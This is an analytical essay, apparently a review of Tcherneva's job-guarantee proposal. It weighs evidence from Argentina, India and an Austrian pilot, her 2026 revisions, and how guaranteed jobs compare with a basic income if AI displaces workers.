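The book cites Argentina's Plan Jefes as one example of a successful programme. Argentina launched it after its economy collapsed in 2001, drawing on a proposal that Tcherneva and her colleagues had developed in the United States. By her account, it was running within a few months, employed 13 percent of the labour force and shrank steadily as the economy recovered. Most participants were women. The government later moved women from the jobs to cash transfers, although Tcherneva reports that they preferred the jobs.

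Argentina's programme is good evidence that a government can create a very large number of jobs quickly. It is weaker evidence for the buffer stock, because the programme probably shrank partly for political reasons. Tcherneva says it was too short-lived for anyone to study its long-term benefits. She also helped to design the model for it, so an independent evaluation would carry more weight than her account. Kumar complains that the book doesn't discuss how circumstances in Argentina and India differ from those in the United States. The difference from Argentina is large, because a country emerging from a financial collapse has far more idle workers than the United States had in 2019.

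### India

India's programme lasted much longer. A 2005 law known as MGNREGA gave every rural household a right to 100 days of paid work a year. In her 2025 speech *Democratic Renewal and the Green Job Guarantee*, Tcherneva called it the largest job guarantee in the world and credited it with raising wages, reducing hunger and building roads, wells and irrigation systems. Kasy and Lehner cite a study by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that a reform to the programme brought large benefits to the wider economy with no loss of private employment.

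India's parliament passed a law to replace MGNREGA within two months of Tcherneva's speech, and the law took effect on 1 July 2026. It raises the guarantee to 125 days of work but changes who pays, as the People's Archive of Rural India explains in *Viksit Bharat-Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. Under MGNREGA, funding followed the demand for work. Now the central government sets a ceiling for each state in advance, and the state pays for everything above it. Most states must also pay 40 percent of the cost below the ceiling. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, reported that states' spending would rise fourfold, to 353 billion rupees.

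Each state now has a reason to turn people away, which Tcherneva's federal funding is supposed to prevent. In June 2026 a coalition of rural workers' groups asked the government to halt the change, alleging that officials were already restricting work and that facial-recognition attendance checks were excluding people (Nitnaware, 2026, *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout*). The government says the transition has been seamless. Its figures show 317 million days of work for 22 million households (IANS, October 2026, *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme*), an average of only about 14 days each, though the scheme was a few months old and demand for work varies with the seasons.

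The new law also suspends the work for up to 60 days a year during the busiest farming periods, which keeps the scheme from competing with farmers for workers. Tcherneva, by contrast, wants her programme to compete with private employers.

India's programme offers little evidence about what would happen to prices or private employers in the United States, because its jobs are rural, limited to part of the year and pay about $3 to $5 a day. It is more useful as evidence about politics. In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva argues that programmes like these have fallen short because governments gave them too little money or never meant them to last. She may well be right, but a future Congress could also underfund or end her programme, even if the law called it permanent.

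### Austria

The best evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. It includes Marienthal, where researchers in the 1930s famously studied how mass unemployment affected people after a factory closed. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. People first had to attend about eight weeks of training to keep their benefits. They could turn down the job without a penalty, but nobody who received an offer did so.

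Over the whole period, 112 people were eligible and 80 of them found jobs. Of these, 45 worked for a new social enterprise, 22 had subsidized jobs with regular employers and 13 had unsubsidized jobs. The social enterprise employed carpenters, tailors and gardeners, among others. It started a public vegetable garden and took on projects such as refurbishing the local museum.

Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the pilot, sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start work four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had started, its members' income averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for those still waiting. The first group was also more active, felt more recognized by others and reported higher well-being. Kasy and Lehner found no clear effect on physical health, depression or anxiety. The extra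 money may explain some of the improvement, but they doubt it explains all of it.

They also compared participants with similar people in nearby towns that had no job guarantee. The table gives the average number of days people spent in different situations over three and a half years.

| Average days per person | Gramatneusiedl | Comparison towns |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized work | 556 | 38 |
| Unsubsidized work | 198 | 169 |
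| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| Registered as unemployed | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labour force | 201 | 314 |

The guarantee greatly increased the time people spent working, but more than 90 percent of the increase was in subsidized jobs. Participants spent only 29 more days in unsubsidized jobs than people elsewhere, which partly supports Kumar's doubt.

Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1 percent of working-age people. Total unemployment seems to have fallen by about one percentage point, but some comparison towns did as well or better without a guarantee, so this drop could be due to chance. Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the programme took jobs from other residents, or that people stopped looking for work while they waited to become eligible.

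The cost results are more favourable to Tcherneva's proposal than those of the Levy simulation. Spending on each long-term unemployed person rose by 28 percent, from €850 to €1,092 a month. About 30 percent of the programme's cost went straight back to the state in payroll taxes and social insurance contributions, which would cover most or all of the increase. But Austria was already paying substantial benefits to these people, who had been out of work for nine months or more. Most Americans would have lost their unemployment benefits by then, so the US government would save less by giving them jobs.

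The Gramatneusiedl pilot supports the claim that guaranteed work can make long-term unemployed people better off. It provides little evidence about the rest of the book's case, because it was small and served people whom employers had mostly stopped considering, whereas a US programme would also attract people with badly paid jobs. The pilot also didn't test the single wage, since participants earned at least the minimum that Austria's collective agreements set for their occupation and experience. That is closer to the plan Collins describes.

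### The 2026 revision

In her Bordeaux speech in October 2025, Tcherneva called the job guarantee the economy's "most effective automatic stabilizer". Six months later, in *After the Wreckage*, she wrote that this framing "was useful but is no longer sufficient". She still thinks the programme would soften recessions, but that doesn't stop employers from stealing wages, changing schedules without notice or classing employees as contractors. Her example is an Uber driver who could leave for a public job with regular hours and full benefits, such as delivering meals to elderly people. Uber would then have to offer drivers more to keep them.

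She also drops the aim, which she once shared, of keeping the programme as small as possible. She argues that this made sense when the rest of the public sector had enough staff, but that decades of cuts, and the more recent ones by the Department of Government Efficiency, have left it short. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has 433 inspectors for more than 220,000 food facilities and tens of thousands of sites that make drugs and medical devices. The programme's first goal is now to fill gaps in public services at every skill level, and its second is to guarantee a job to anyone who wants one. Tcherneva says it is neither possible nor necessary to clearly separate this kind of job guarantee from public investment.

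The pay also changes, from the book's single wage to "prevailing rates where applicable" above a guaranteed floor. Tcherneva mentions a base wage of $20 an hour, up from $15, though most of the increase only makes up for inflation since 2019. The book's rule, under which the wage rises only with productivity, would have allowed only about $17.

These changes address several of the critics' objections. Childcare and home care could become permanent jobs, as Bruenig wanted, and many workers would earn the local rate, as in the plan Collins describes. But Tcherneva had rejected that plan partly because it would weaken the programme's effect on prices, and she doesn't explain why this no longer worries her.

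Suppose hospital aides earn $22 an hour. Under the book's plan, an aide who loses her job can earn $15 in the programme, and a hospital can easily outbid that. Under the new plan she might earn $22 in a public clinic, so the hospital has to offer more. If hospitals raise their pay to $24, the prevailing rate rises and the clinic has to match it. The programme's wages then follow private wages up, although the programme was supposed to hold private wages steady. It also can't release the aide in a boom without leaving the clinic short of staff.

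Tcherneva could preserve part of the argument by splitting the programme in two. Permanent public services would pay market wages, and a separate pool of jobs at the floor wage would be open to anyone still without work. The pool could act as a buffer stock much as the book describes. But the public services would compete for workers like any other employer, and the more people they hired, the fewer would be left in the pool to restrain wages.

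Tcherneva writes that the job guarantee stabilizes "the most essential price in the economy (the wage)", but a programme that paid prevailing rates would directly fix only the lowest wage. She also argues that free childcare and other public services would make life more affordable. That is probably true for the families who use them, but it doesn't show that prices would stop rising when the economy ran short of workers. The Levy simulation can't settle this either, because it assumed a single $15 wage.

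## Automation, AI and the choice between guaranteed jobs and a basic income

In *After the Wreckage*, Tcherneva lists "the relentless advance of AI displacing entire sectors" among the pressures on working families. She mentions AI only in that clause, but this is a change from *The Case for a Job Guarantee*, where she blamed managers rather than machines for lost jobs. As Collins points out, she wrote that book before AI's threat to jobs became visible.

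### Why she expects there to be work

Tcherneva responds to the claim that technology will make jobs obsolete partly in the book and partly in her 2018 answers to common questions, which are now the FAQ on the book's website.

1. Managers remove jobs, not machines. In a passage of the book that Haim quotes in *Jobgarantie*, she writes that "management, in pursuit of aggressive cost cutting, has pitted workers against machines".
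2. Some jobs ought to go. In the book she says that firms can't automate dangerous work, such as truck driving and meatpacking, fast enough.
3. Plenty of work will still need people. According to Kumar, the book points out that most jobs are now in services, and that nothing replaces the human touch in hospice care. In the FAQ, Tcherneva adds that people still pay extra for good teaching in person, and that technology creates new jobs as it removes old ones.
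4. A government can offer jobs whatever machines can do. This comes from the FAQ, where she writes that "robots cannot vote" and that societies decide how to use technology.

IKEA illustrates her point about managers. Trattner (2026), in *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, reports that by the summer of 2026 the company's customer-service bot was handling nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it. IKEA kept its 8,500 call-centre workers and retrained them to take the harder calls and sell interior design by video. Other companies have cut staff before the software could replace them. Rashkovan (2026), in *Out of Office*, links to a January Harvard Business Review article arguing that firms were laying people off because of AI's potential, not its performance.

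But managers choose among the options that technology gives them, and cost cutting isn't their only motive. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, said in October that if he ran it today he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems rather than 20 staff who had PhDs or were working towards them. He defends the remark in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). The council isn't run for profit, so if Furman is right, a public employer might also prefer AI to human staff.

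Tcherneva's case is stronger for care work, but some of the jobs she suggests are desk jobs. In one FAQ example, disabled people who would find physical work difficult build a database of materials salvaged from vacant lots. In another, teachers' aides help prepare lesson plans. AI now does both tasks quickly and cheaply. This matters because the guarantee covers everyone who wants to work, including people who can't lift an elderly patient or clear a trail.

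Tcherneva is right that the government can offer jobs however much work is automated. It could, for example, pay someone to catalogue bricks that a computer had already catalogued. But that work wouldn't be useful, and she insists that the work should be. Her argument therefore depends on there being enough useful work that people do better than machines, or that other people want a person to do.

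### Employment so far

AI hasn't yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. According to Sperling's *On AI* (2026), the unemployment rate was 4.1 percent in November 2026, though 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In February, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that job creation had been near zero over the previous year. The labour force had barely grown either, which helps explain why unemployment stayed close to what many economists consider its long-run level.

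The clearest signs of trouble are among young people. At Davos in January, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a 13 percent fall in employment among workers in their early to mid-twenties in occupations exposed to AI, according to Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026). Employment grew where AI helped workers rather than replacing them. The unemployment rate can miss this damage, because a computer science graduate who waits tables counts as employed. She might well prefer a guaranteed job, but it would not solve her problem, which is that nobody will hire her as a programmer.

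Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) writes that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all three at once. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will leave a class of Americans permanently idle. If it did, Tcherneva's plan would face its hardest test.

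### If 8 million jobs don't come back

Suppose AI permanently removes 8 million American jobs, and everyone who loses one takes a guaranteed job. Without the programme, unemployment would more than double from its current level of about 7 million.

At first the programme works as it did for the furniture factory. An insurance company lays off 200 claims handlers in a recession, and they take public jobs. When the economy recovers, the insurer buys more computing power instead of rehiring them, so they stay in the programme, along with millions of others.

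The programme would still act as an automatic stabilizer, growing in recessions and shrinking in booms, but around a higher level. If it would otherwise have employed between 4 and 10 million people, it would now employ between 12 and 18 million. Tcherneva expected 16 million at most. The extra 8 million jobs would cost about $374 billion a year at $46,800 each, or about $500 billion at her newer base wage of $20 an hour, with the same allowances for benefits and materials. The promise that spending falls back once private employers recover would no longer hold.

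The effect on prices is less worrying. In *Full Employment*, Doctorow (2020) argues that if robots ever left private firms with no use for labour, the government could hire everyone without causing inflation, because no firm would be bidding for the same workers. With 8 million jobs gone, firms would still want most of the workforce, so his argument applies only in part. Guaranteed workers would also compete with everyone else for housing. But most of the claims handlers would earn less than before, and so spend less.

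In the FAQ, Tcherneva welcomes people who want to stay in the programme and suggests making some of their jobs permanent public posts. If the programme grew too big, the government could use training, subsidies or tax cuts to move people into private work. None of these would help much if firms had stopped needing the workers. She also suggests that guaranteed jobs could offer full-time pay for a 30- or 35-hour week, which private employers would then have to match. This could spread the remaining work among more people. But full pay for 30 hours instead of 40 makes each hour a third more expensive, which gives firms another reason to automate.

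An accountant who earned $90,000 would lose nearly two-thirds of her pay by taking a guaranteed job at $31,200. Tcherneva says in the FAQ that the programme isn't meant to provide well-paid work for unemployed engineers, accountants and managers, because they tend to find new jobs sooner and have savings to live on until then. That was a reasonable assumption in 2018. If AI does most accounting, the accountant may never find another job like her old one, and her savings will run out. The guaranteed job would give her health insurance and something to do, but probably wouldn't cover her mortgage.

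Under the 2026 version of the plan, a worker displaced by AI might earn the going rate in a government office, unless the office made the same choice as Furman. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan proposes insurance for such workers, which seems closer to what they need.

### Guaranteed jobs or cash

Kumar complains that the book never explicitly says why a job guarantee is better than a UBI. She infers that guaranteed jobs produce useful things, reduce the psychological burden of unemployment and give people dignity. Tcherneva does argue the point in the FAQ, where she says that people with a basic income would still want jobs and fail to find them, and that cash doesn't create childcare, housing or clean public spaces where these are scarce.

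A guaranteed job would pay someone able to work full-time $31,200 a year, while Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign proposed giving every adult $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year. Yang's plan would cost over $3 trillion a year before taxes recovered some of it from people who didn't need it. But cash is a cheaper way to deliver the same income to any one person. In Tcherneva's plan, benefits and overheads make up a third of the $46,800 annual cost of each job. Sperling recounts that Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him cash was cheaper when he was planning the New Deal, and he chose jobs anyway.

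With a guaranteed job, the public also gets the worker's labour. A UBI produces no services directly, although recipients may spend more time caring for relatives or volunteering. This difference matters especially to MMT economists, because a UBI increases what people can buy without necessarily increasing what the economy produces.

The best argument for a UBI is that it would support people who are too ill or too old to work. Kumar asks whether it would serve them better than a job guarantee, and it clearly would, since a job guarantee offers them only the services that other people provide. Tcherneva accepts that they need other income support, but officials would still have to decide who is too ill to work, with forms and checks that a UBI would avoid.

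UBI's defenders also value the freedom it gives people who can work. In *AI will rapidly transform the labor market exacerbating inequality insecurity and poverty*, Santens calls for an unconditional payment that rises steadily as a dividend from AI. Kasy and Lehner, who studied the Austrian job guarantee, argue in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) that a worker with an income she can't lose can refuse a bad job, leave an abusive partner or stand up to a welfare office. A guaranteed job also gives her an alternative to a bad employer, but she has to work to receive the money.

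### The 1995 study

Tcherneva's main evidence that cash isn't enough is an estimate, from a discussion paper, that 85 to 93 percent of the harm from unemployment is non-financial. The published version, Winkelmann and Winkelmann's *Happiness and unemployment* (1995), puts the share at 81 percent for men and women together. Its estimates from following the same people over time are 91 percent for men and 73 percent for women.

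Winkelmann and Winkelmann used a German survey that asked people every year from 1984 to 1989 how happy they were with their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1984 employed people averaged 7.7 and unemployed people 5.9. In their model for men and women together, unemployment lowered the score for well-being by 0.47 among people with the same household income. The effect of income was 0.28. They assumed that losing a job cuts income by 40 percent, which put the financial harm at 0.4 × 0.28, or 0.11. The total harm was 0.58, of which 81 percent was non-financial.

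This slightly understates the financial harm, because the model uses the logarithm of income, which counts a 40 percent fall as 0.51, not 0.4. Correcting for this makes the non-financial share about 77 percent overall and 68 percent for women. But a partner's earnings would often keep household income from falling that much. The bigger problem is that most of these people lost income temporarily and had West German benefits to fall back on, while an accountant whose profession disappears could lose far more.

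Still, the evidence supports the general finding. Using surveys of 3.3 million Americans, Helliwell and Huang found in *New measures of the costs of unemployment* (2011) that the non-financial harm to unemployed people was several times as large as the harm from lost income. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that unemployment benefits reduce the distress of losing a job by about 25 percent.

A UBI might also reduce the rest of the harm. Winkelmann and Winkelmann also found that people outside the labour force, neither working nor looking for work, averaged 7.4, almost as high as the employed. Being without a job seems to hurt much less when a person isn't trying to find one, so a UBI might help some unemployed people feel better by letting them stop looking. But many people outside the labour force had retired or were raising children, and a 45-year-old whom AI has pushed out of work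 may not feel as they do. Winkelmann and Winkelmann concluded that governments should create jobs rather than only replace lost income.

A German trial gives more direct evidence about cash. Researchers including Kasy gave randomly chosen people €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients were about as likely to work as people who received nothing, and they reported much better mental health, more purpose in life and greater satisfaction. Some of the improvement lasted after the payments stopped. Their taxes and social insurance contributions fell by about €90 a month, partly because a few moved to part-time work.

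So money can improve parts of life that Tcherneva associates with work. But the recipients mostly had jobs or could get them, and several American and Canadian trials found weaker effects on mental health or none. Kasy and Lehner conclude that the two policies complement each other, with a basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs for people long out of work. This seems right for today's economy. If AI eliminated millions of jobs, many more people would be in the position of the Austrian participants, and guaranteed jobs would need a larger role.

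### Three policies in one model

*Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies* (D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues, 2025) compares a job guarantee, a basic income and a shorter working week using a model of the French economy. In the model, new technologies become more likely to save a lot of labour from 2023. Without any new policy, this raises unemployment in 2050 by about 1.5 percentage points.

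Under the job guarantee, the government hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage. The basic income pays every working-age adult €5,580 a year and replaces or reduces some other benefits. A wealth tax of up to 5 percent helps fund either policy. The third option cuts the working week from 35 to 30 hours over five years with no loss of pay. The results are medians from 500 runs of each scenario. The Gini coefficient in the table measures income inequality on a scale from 0 to 100, and reaches 35.2 without any of the policies.

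| Result in 2050 | Job guarantee | Shorter week | Basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 5.6% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| Gini coefficient | 29.0 | 32.5 | 31.3 |
| Public deficit | About 6% of GDP | Falls | About 6% of GDP |

The job guarantee reduces unemployment most in the model, largely because it is the only policy under which the government hires the unemployed. It also reduces inequality more than the basic income does, but the basic income is only €465 a month, and a larger one would reduce inequality more and cost more. The model also assumes that demand drives output and that the economy doesn't return to full employment by itself. Tcherneva shares these assumptions, but many economists don't. Relative to the workforce, the shock in the model is about a third as large as the loss of 8 million American jobs.

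The combinations may be more useful to policymakers. With a job guarantee, a shorter week and the wealth tax, unemployment in 2050 is at most 5 percent and the deficit at most 3.7 percent of GDP. A job guarantee and a basic income together raise the deficit to 11 percent. These results lend some support to Tcherneva's suggestion of a shorter week, although in the model employers pay for it through higher hourly wages.

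### The debate in 2026

Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Bill Clinton and Obama, wants full employment to be the goal if AI destroys jobs on a large scale. He says supporters of UBI and of newer plans to pay everyone an "AI dividend" undervalue the purpose people find in work and forget that workers need a tight labour market to win higher wages. He also thinks these payments would take money from job creation and miss the chance to create good jobs in fields such as care. He cites research showing that men who joined Roosevelt's Civilian Conservation Corps lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives.

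Tcherneva makes similar points about work and care, but his worry about money doesn't fit her theory well. If the government can't run out of dollars, paying a dividend doesn't limit what it can spend on a jobs programme unless the two together cause inflation.

Some of UBI's most famous supporters have lost interest in it. Sam Altman now talks about "universal basic compute" and Elon Musk about "universal high wealth", as Read notes in *Whatever happened to U.B.I.?*. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution in October for a federal job guarantee with locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

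This renewed interest may not be a response to Tcherneva's book, because Americans have proposed job guarantees since Roosevelt's time. D'Alessandro and colleagues cite the book, but Kasy and Lehner don't mention it in their brief.

At Pressley's wage of $25 an hour, a full-time worker would earn $52,000 a year, which would help the accountant far more than $31,200. With Tcherneva's allowances for benefits and materials, each job would cost $78,000 a year, and 8 million jobs would cost $624 billion. Private employers would have to match the $25 wage, even in places where many workers now earn much less. Some would replace those workers with AI instead.
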